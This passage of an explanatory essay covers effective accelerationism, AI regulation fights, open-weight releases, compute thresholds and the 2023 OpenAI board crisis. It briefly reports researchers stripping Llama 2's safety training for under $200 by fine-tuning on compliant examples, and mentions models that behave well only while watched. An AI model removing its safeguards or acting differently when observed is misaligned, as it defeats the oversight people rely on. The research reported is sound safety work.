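Even if physics did favour intelligent civilisations, it would not follow that people ought to help. A reader made this point in a comment on the *Notes*, with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil. If growth is a law of nature, regulators cannot stop it and no movement is needed to defend it. If they can stop it, e/acc needs some other reason for wanting it. Verdon's other reason is that consciousness is precious, as many people who fear extinction would agree, and that a civilisation must "grow or die".

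Thermodynamics also doesn't determine how fast anything should happen. At ordinary pressure graphite is more stable than diamond, but diamond turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to see. Reaction rates are the subject of kinetics, and a reaction that releases energy too quickly can cause an explosion. The argument that we should reach the place we are already heading sooner therefore depends entirely on the claim that the destination is good and that haste doesn't change it. People who fear misalignment dispute this claim because they think a slower arrival would leave time to make AI safe.

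Fisher's theorem is correct, but it is about reproduction. Suppose half of a population leaves one offspring each, the other half leaves three, and offspring take after their parents. The average is two. In the next generation, three quarters belong to the more fertile type, and the average rises to 2.5. If everyone had left two, the average would have stayed at two. This calculation doesn't measure whether anyone is better off. A virus can be very fit, and so can a company that sells something addictive. Selection also works by letting the less fit fail, so although it is good for improving phones, it is a bad way to learn about a mistake that kills everyone.

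The argument against central control is the best part of the doctrine, and it doesn't depend on the physics. Economists have long argued that planners cannot gather the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. This is a strong objection to a ministry deciding what AI should be for. It is a weaker objection to a narrow rule, such as a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, because such a rule can leave everything else to the market.

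### Would competition keep people safe?

Verdon responded to the fear of extinction on the podcast in December 2023. He argued that customers do not want AI that behaves unpredictably, especially if whoever deploys a system is liable for what it does, as he thought they should be. Firms would therefore pay for reliability, he said, and independent auditors would appear because buyers would want proof. He also argued that if open models stayed close behind the best private ones, no company or government could use AI to dominate everyone else. He considered such domination far more likely than a machine uprising. When Fridman raised Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour AIs over people, Verdon answered that people are doing the selecting, much as they did when they turned wolves into dogs.

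This is e/acc's best argument, and it probably holds for ordinary faults, since a company whose chatbot insults customers will lose them. Applying it to extinction requires several further assumptions. Buyers must be able to tell a safe system from one that behaves well only while people are watching. The harm must fall on someone who can sue, and the firm responsible must be able to pay, but after extinction no court would be left to award damages. The AIs must also check one another in ways that protect people, but two AI companies could compete fiercely and both push humans aside. The comparison with dogs has a similar gap, because the people who bred them were cleverer than wolves and controlled the breeding. Fridman objected that markets suffer from poor information and manipulation. Verdon said this was why free speech mattered, but free speech helps only if somebody knows the relevant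 facts and can say them.

He refused to give a p(doom). He said that society is too chaotic to forecast and that evolution has left people quicker to imagine disasters than good outcomes. That is a fair objection to precise numbers, but the same chaos undermines his earlier claim in the conversation that physics makes a "better and grander" future statistically likely.

### The founder and his followers

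Critics often assumed that everyone who used the label believed the fifth premise. Mowshowitz thought Verdon would knowingly accept human extinction, but added that most of his followers would not. Citing surveys, he estimated that perhaps 15% of those willing to put e/acc in their Twitter profiles endorsed that position. The estimate is uncertain because there is no membership list from which to draw a fair sample, and some people in a movement built on jokes will not answer seriously. The answers also depend heavily on whether the question describes people dying or gradually turning into something else.

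Verdon's position is less clear than his critics suggested. Yudkowsky thought he and Verdon agreed about what would happen and differed only on whether it would be terrible. But on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon said the likeliest future was one in which people augment themselves with AI and live alongside entirely non-biological machines. Those who chose to slow down would "get left behind". The *Notes* also dismiss the worry that unconscious machines might replace conscious beings, arguing that these "zombie" intelligences would lose out in evolution. They offer no evidence for this claim, although e/acc depends heavily on it. If it is wrong, the process e/acc supporters want to accelerate could fill the universe with activity that nobody experiences, which would be a failure by e/acc's own standards.

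Many other supporters simply liked technology, or wanted open weights to keep a few companies from controlling AI. The New Atlantis reports an informal Twitter poll in which effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right. It also quotes Bayeslord, another founder, as saying that "reliability engineering is valuable work" and that he was tired of tweets claiming e/acc opposed alignment research.

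### Tags, jokes and "decels"

E/acc spread in 2023 largely as a tag. Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, added it to their Twitter profiles, as did the co-founders of several software companies. Adding the tag took seconds and didn't require accepting the movement's thermodynamic arguments, so both an open-source programmer and a billionaire investor could use it. Jokes also helped it spread, beginning with the founder's name, a play on Jeff Bezos. Studio Dirt called Jezos a "prime vector" of the movement through his memes, and noted that Verdon had told Forbes his persona's intensity was "what gets algorithmically amplified". The founders also held discussions in Twitter Spaces, the platform's live audio rooms. In one in March 2023, the musician Grimes told them "You are freaking people out" and warned that frightened nonprofits would push for regulation.

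The insult "decel", short for decelerationist, helped the movement as much as any argument did. *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023) found that it was often aimed at people who wanted AI slowed for safety's sake. The word also covered cautious employees of big technology firms and supporters of degrowth, who want rich economies to produce and consume less. Mowshowitz complained that most of the AI critics it was aimed at, himself included, were keener than almost anyone on nuclear power and other new technology. "Decel" turned a dispute about AI into one about technology in general, which e/acc was much more likely to win. The journalist Io Dodds summed up the movement's recruitment pitch as champions of progress against "the forces of doom and despair".

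Andreessen described the same division at greater length in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published on 16 October 2023. It listed Jezos and Bayeslord among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. In a section on enemies, which he said were bad ideas rather than bad people, Andreessen wrote that a campaign against technology had demoralised society for six decades under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". These names covered the concerns of both AI ethics researchers and people who feared extinction, two groups that had attacked each other that spring.

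The manifesto's most serious charge was that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were a form of murder. This is a real argument, but it depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. On the very generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would, by a rough calculation, lead to as many deaths on average as a 0.75% chance of everyone dying. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, even leaving out future generations. Someone who puts that risk at 20% can easily believe a year of safety research would reduce it by that much, while someone who thinks the risk is close to zero, or that a pause would not reduce it, will see only the deaths caused by delay.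 Andreessen treated the risk as a demoralising idea, so he never made this comparison in the manifesto.

Even people who wanted faster growth disliked the tone. Mollman quotes the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein, who called this sort of futurism "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice". Klein thought so much contempt for the rest of society would turn people against growth.

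### Forbes names Beff Jezos

On the evening of Friday 1 December 2023, Forbes published an article by Emily Baker-White that identified Jezos as Verdon. The main evidence was a voice comparison. The National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver found that Forbes's recordings of Jezos speaking in Twitter Spaces matched its recordings of talks Verdon had given under his own name. According to Verdon, the reporters had also searched company filings and looked at his private Facebook account. He said that one reporter had approached him on a Thursday with only part of the story, that colleagues then pooled their notes, and that he learned how much they had when they contacted his investors. In an interview with Forbes, he described himself as "just a gentle Canadian".

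Forbes said that identifying Jezos was in the public interest. Pirate Wires (2023), a newsletter sympathetic to e/acc, obtained emails in which Baker-White said she and her editors had reached that conclusion. It objected that Jezos was the unofficial leader of a "plucky, pro-technology meme community" with 50,000 followers and an early-stage startup. It also accused Forbes of hinting at links to white supremacy, and asked whether anyone in technology should speak to Forbes again.

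Some of Verdon's firmest opponents agreed that Forbes had behaved badly. Mowshowitz wrote that nobody should unmask people, even those whose policies might kill everyone. The blogger Scott Alexander, a leading figure in the rationalist community that Jezos mocked, condemned the article even more strongly. Alexander had deleted his own blog in 2020 because *The New York Times* planned to print his full name.

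Verdon argued that anonymity lets people challenge the powerful and have their ideas judged on merit. He said that AI executives cared what his community thought and now knew where to apply pressure. But their attention also supports naming him, because it made the account more than a private hobby. A better reason for naming him was his company, Extropic, which was developing hardware for AI. Jezos regularly accused the leading AI firms of supporting regulation out of self-interest, and readers could not know that he had a financial interest in the subject too. Whether that justified naming him is debatable, since Forbes could have reported that the account's owner ran an AI startup without giving his name. Most of his readers probably already assumed that he worked in technology.

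Verdon confirmed his identity on Twitter, announced his company and began giving interviews under his own name. He had given his follower count as just over 50,000 when Forbes approached him, and Studio Dirt soon counted 67,100.

Verdon was less eager to face his critics. He had already backed out of a debate with Hendrycks, and when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered him one, he refused and accused Patel of promoting worthless cryptocurrencies. He did agree to debate Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, and the two spoke for several hours in early 2024. Verdon was civil and conceded that growth and energy were not the only things he valued in themselves. Both men said afterwards that the debate had gone well. Verdon then accused Leahy on Twitter of calling for violence, because Leahy had said that a society's limits on competition ultimately rest on the state's use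 of force. Yudkowsky had faced the same accusation for much the same argument the previous spring. The contrast between Verdon's conduct in the debate and on Twitter suggests that part of the hostility came from what Twitter rewarded, as he had partly admitted.

### From Twitter to Washington

The e/acc subculture shrank after 2023, and its large London meetups reportedly ended, but its positions gained political support. Andreessen backed Donald Trump in the 2024 election, and Trump then appointed David Sacks, an investor and co-host of the technology podcast All-In, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, September 2026) referred to the president's "accelerationist AI doctrine" and described the alliance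 between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley as remarkably durable.

*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that month that leading voices in the administration had also begun attacking effective altruism, e/acc's old target. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described how the government used memes, e/acc's favourite medium, to cast effective altruists as the enemy. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and set off new calls for regulation, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Jezos had said much the same about the warnings of 2023. Critics of the campaign called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI risk, according to *How 'Effective Altruism'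 went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

It is hard to say how much e/acc contributed to this. Investors had their own reasons to oppose regulation, and officials could agree with them without accepting a theory of entropy. Some of the administration's policies also fit the doctrine badly. In 2025 Trump imposed broad tariffs, cancelled research grants and set a $100,000 fee on new visas for skilled foreign workers, all of which restrict the open competition that the *Notes* recommend. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues that the accelerationists had badly damaged their own cause. In 2023 Verdon had called for a "separation of AI and state" because he feared what a government and a few large companies might do together, but three years later his movement's slogans were most useful to a government that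 worked closely with the industry.

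## AI regulation, the Bletchley summit and the firing of Sam Altman

In 2023, accelerationists most wanted to stop a rule requiring a licence to build powerful AI, and Altman was its best-known advocate. He told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May that the government might require licensing and testing for models "above a threshold of capabilities", as Hendrix (2023) recorded in *Transcript*. A new agency would issue the licences and could "take that license away", according to Cheddar. GeekWire (2023) reported that Altman wanted oversight to focus on the few firms, including his own, that could train the largest models. IBM's Christina Montgomery, who testified beside him, asked Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Her plan would put the heaviest duties on, for example, a lender that used a model to judge borrowers, while Altman's would put them on the lab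 that trained the model.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics accused Altman of seeking regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. They argued that a large lab can gain from a costly rule because smaller competitors can't afford to comply. If a licence cost $10 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers, a company with $1 billion in revenue would lose 1% of it, while a startup with $5 million would close. Legislators are more willing to pass such a rule if they fear extinction, the argument went, and the large labs publicise that fear. The critics concluded that the warnings serve the labs and that the public should discount them.

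Andreessen made the best-known version of the charge on 6 June in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay for his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz. He compared the campaign for AI rules to the campaign for Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink ruined lives, and bootleggers profited because it shut down their legal competitors. In his comparison, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI and the bootleggers were chief executives. "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel," he said on a podcast that Fortune (2023) quoted in July. He also questioned the Baptists' motives, calling their position "a conspiracy theory about math and code" and saying that some of them earned a living from alarm.

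At the end of October, LeCun wrote on Twitter that Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, were lobbying for regulatory capture of the industry, and that Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition. He said that a few companies would control AI if the lobbying succeeded. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's main AI research team, told an Australian newspaper that some large firms were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with free models. Hinton replied on Twitter that his departure from Google did not fit the idea of a conspiracy by big technology firms.

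A claim can be true even if a company has a motive to repeat it. The economist Bruce Yandle coined "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983 to explain how regulations win support, and his theory does not address whether the Baptists are right about drink. Many of those who warned about AI had nothing to sell, and Yudkowsky wanted to close the labs altogether. Altman had written in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, so he did not invent the fear to win a licence. Andreessen also had a motive, since his firm invests in startups that licensing would burden.

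Incumbents who sincerely fear AI may still design a licence that suits them, but what OpenAI did next doesn't look much like a plan to get one. In June 2023 TIME reported that the company had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that put safety duties on developers of models costing over $100 million to train. By May 2025 Altman was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). He seems to have wanted light rules throughout, and to have asked for stricter ones mainly while politicians wanted to hear it.

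### LLaMA and open weights

Licensing was hardest to reconcile with open weights, the release of a model's learned parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the files for anyone to download. Hobbyists soon had the smaller versions running on laptops. In July Meta released Llama 2 openly and let almost any business use it for free. A licensing agency could order OpenAI to switch off a model, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Strict licensing would probably have made it illegal to release a powerful model's weights openly.

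Defenders of open weights thought that would be a disaster. A university that has a model's parameters can look for bias or security flaws without asking a company's permission. AI ethics researchers had long wanted this kind of access. A small firm or a poor country can build on the model without depending on an American supplier that may raise its prices or change its terms. LeCun added that people will eventually get most of their information through AI systems, and that a handful of companies should not decide what those systems show them.

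The case against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can take them back. Within days, Microsoft could limit conversations with Sydney to five turns because every user reached it through Microsoft's servers. Llama 2 had safety training, but in October 2023 researchers including Simon Lermen and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of its effect for less than $200 by training the model further on examples of compliance with harmful requests.

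The two sides differed mainly over how much harm a released model makes possible beyond what people could already do with a search engine. The models of 2023 probably added very little. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND reported no statistically significant difference in quality between mock biological attack plans made with a chatbot and those made with the internet alone. Defenders of openness therefore had the stronger argument about LLaMA. But that result doesn't apply to a much more capable model, and a developer who learns after release that such a model is more dangerous can't undo the release.

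### The executive order and the Bletchley summit

In July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House they would test their models for dangers before release. Anthropic and OpenAI later published policies, in September and December respectively, that require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities, though each company writes and enforces its own policy.

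President Biden's executive order of 30 October went further, but it did not require AI developers to get a licence. It used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Other parts dealt with discrimination in housing and public benefits, labels for synthetic media, and the effects of AI on workers.

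The threshold was so high that the order's main reporting rule applied to no model publicly known at the time. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) in the training text. The largest Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8 × 10^23 operations, or less than 1% of the threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the threshold.

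People worried about extinction liked the reporting requirements in Biden's executive order but noted that it did not limit anything. AI ethics researchers could welcome its sections on discrimination. Andreessen and other investors and founders wrote to Biden that the order's broad definitions might cover open-source developers, and effective accelerationists saw its computing threshold as a first step towards rationing computation.

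Two days later Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, opened an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain launched an institute to test such models, several companies agreed to let governments test theirs before release, and the participants backed an international scientific report led by Bengio.

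For those who feared extinction, it was a remarkable success that the United States and China had both signed a declaration warning of catastrophe, although it was not binding. More than 100 unions, charities and academics had already called the summit a missed opportunity that shut out the workers and communities AI affected most. Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking in London that week, asked whether it was not "existential" for an old man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Enthusiasts had feared the beginnings of a world regulator, but Sunak had said he would not rush to regulate, and he ended the summit by interviewing Musk for an audience on Twitter. The ethics researchers' worry about the agenda proved justified in one respect when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias.

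Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, but California used the order's figure of 10^26 operations in SB 53, its 2025 law on the largest AI models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

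A rule based on computation alone therefore fails to cover some of the models it was meant to cover. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this very bad news for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, though a commenter noted that Anthropic's very largest models may still exceed the figure. Yudkowsky had anticipated the problem when he asked for a cap that fell over time. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which would be odd if the company were pursuing regulatory capture.

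### Five days in November

Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, the dispute moved inside OpenAI. A nonprofit board controlled the company and had a duty to pursue OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, even at investors' expense. Its six members were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University.

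At about noon in California on Friday 17 November, the other four members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as a director. Their public statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that evening and tweeted an account of the video calls on which he and Altman were told.

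By Saturday investors were pressing for Altman's return. He tweeted that he loved the OpenAI team, and dozens of employees reposted the message with a heart. The directors stayed almost silent. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified that they had heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning staff to say "There's been an evil coup".

On Sunday Altman tweeted a photograph of himself in OpenAI's office with a visitor's badge, and most observers expected a deal for his return. That night the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim CEO (Robison 2023, *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO*). Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, tweeted that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft.

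On Monday, OpenAI's staff threatened in a letter to follow Altman and Greg Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Zahn (2023), in *What to know about new OpenAI interim CEO Emmett Shear*, reported about 600 signatures, and eventually more than 700 of some 770 employees signed. Many tweeted the same line, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". They were loyal, but they also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Sutskever signed too, and tweeted that he deeply regretted his "participation in the board's actions".

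Late on Tuesday, OpenAI tweeted that Altman would return under a new board that kept only D'Angelo from the old one. Shear had left by Wednesday 22 November, after about 72 hours in the job, and was "deeply pleased" with the result, according to Taylor (2023), in *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman's replacement*.

### The EA coup and the secret breakthrough

Since the board gave no example of what Altman had done, people on Twitter came up with their own explanations. One was that effective altruists had staged a coup because they thought OpenAI was moving too fast. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA causes, and McCauley had helped oversee an EA charity. Andreessen spent the weekend sharing posts that presented the firing as a victory for "safetyists", "doomers" and "decels", according to Vice's *‘I’m a Doomer’*. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI,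 blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism.

The theory was easy to believe that month because a jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, EA's most famous donor, of fraud on 2 November, and Andreessen had recently listed enemies in his manifesto. Shear's appointment then seemed to confirm it. 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* reported that he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 5% and 50%. The fan fiction was by Yudkowsky. Users also found a September post in which Shear said he wanted AI progress slowed from a speed of 10 to "a 1-2".

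Shear's other posts, and his conduct after he took the job, did not fit the idea that he had been chosen to shut OpenAI down. In August he had described himself as a doomer who was "basically e/acc" about everything except efforts to build human-level AI. He called himself a techno-optimist and compared AGI to a pit of spikes on the road to progress. Many people who feared extinction would have said much the same, but the debate that autumn had no term for someone on both sides. When he took the job, he tweeted that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", and that he would not have accepted without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. Bloomberg reported that he threatened to quit unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

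The other popular theory was that Sutskever had seen something frightening in the laboratory. On 22 November Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a discovery called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems and which some thought might lead to AGI. A source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter. The research was real, and Reuters later linked it to the reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, but none of the directors who have since explained the firing has given it as the reason.

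### What the directors said later

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. A summary that OpenAI published in March 2024 attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances. It said that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Magzter's *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* noted that OpenAI did not release the full report, so outsiders cannot check how well the summary represents it.

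In May 2024, Toner said Altman had for years withheld information from the board and sometimes lied outright. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said (Fortune, 2024). She said he had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had several times given it false information about the company's safety procedures. She also said that after she published a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, he misled other directors in an attempt to remove her. The new board's leaders rejected her claims. They pointed out that ChatGPT had begun as a research project built on a model that was already public, which weakens her ChatGPT example.

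Sworn testimony in Musk's suit against OpenAI supports the complaint about Altman's honesty. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and he hadn't checked her stories with the others involved. Murati testified that Altman was "creating chaos" by telling different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Altman told the jury he was honest and trustworthy. Sutskever said at the trial that he had backed Altman's return to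 keep the company from being destroyed.

This is strong evidence that the firing was not an EA coup. The case against Altman came from two senior executives with no known involvement in effective altruism, and the vote needed Sutskever and D'Angelo as well as Toner and McCauley. Sutskever had at one point supported removing Toner from the board. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. People planning a takeover would presumably have prepared a better public explanation for the firing.

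Safety mattered to the decision, though less directly than people on Twitter supposed. The board's job was to judge whether OpenAI was developing AI safely, which it could not do if it had false information about safety procedures. WilmerHale's finding is compatible with this, since directors can distrust a chief executive's reports without thinking any product is dangerous.

The accusation is more convincing about what the directors did after the firing. Sutskever testified that executives warned them the company would collapse without Altman, and that Toner answered that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. He also described brief talks that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and recalled that Toner favoured it most among the directors. An ordinary board would hardly have considered either outcome. But OpenAI had deliberately given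 its board the power to put the mission before the company's survival, and Altman had praised that arrangement to the Senate in May.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, as did Jan Leike, who had led its research on controlling superhuman AI with him. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). On 18 May 2026, the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours because he had sued too late (Fortune, 2026), and it did not rule on their merits.
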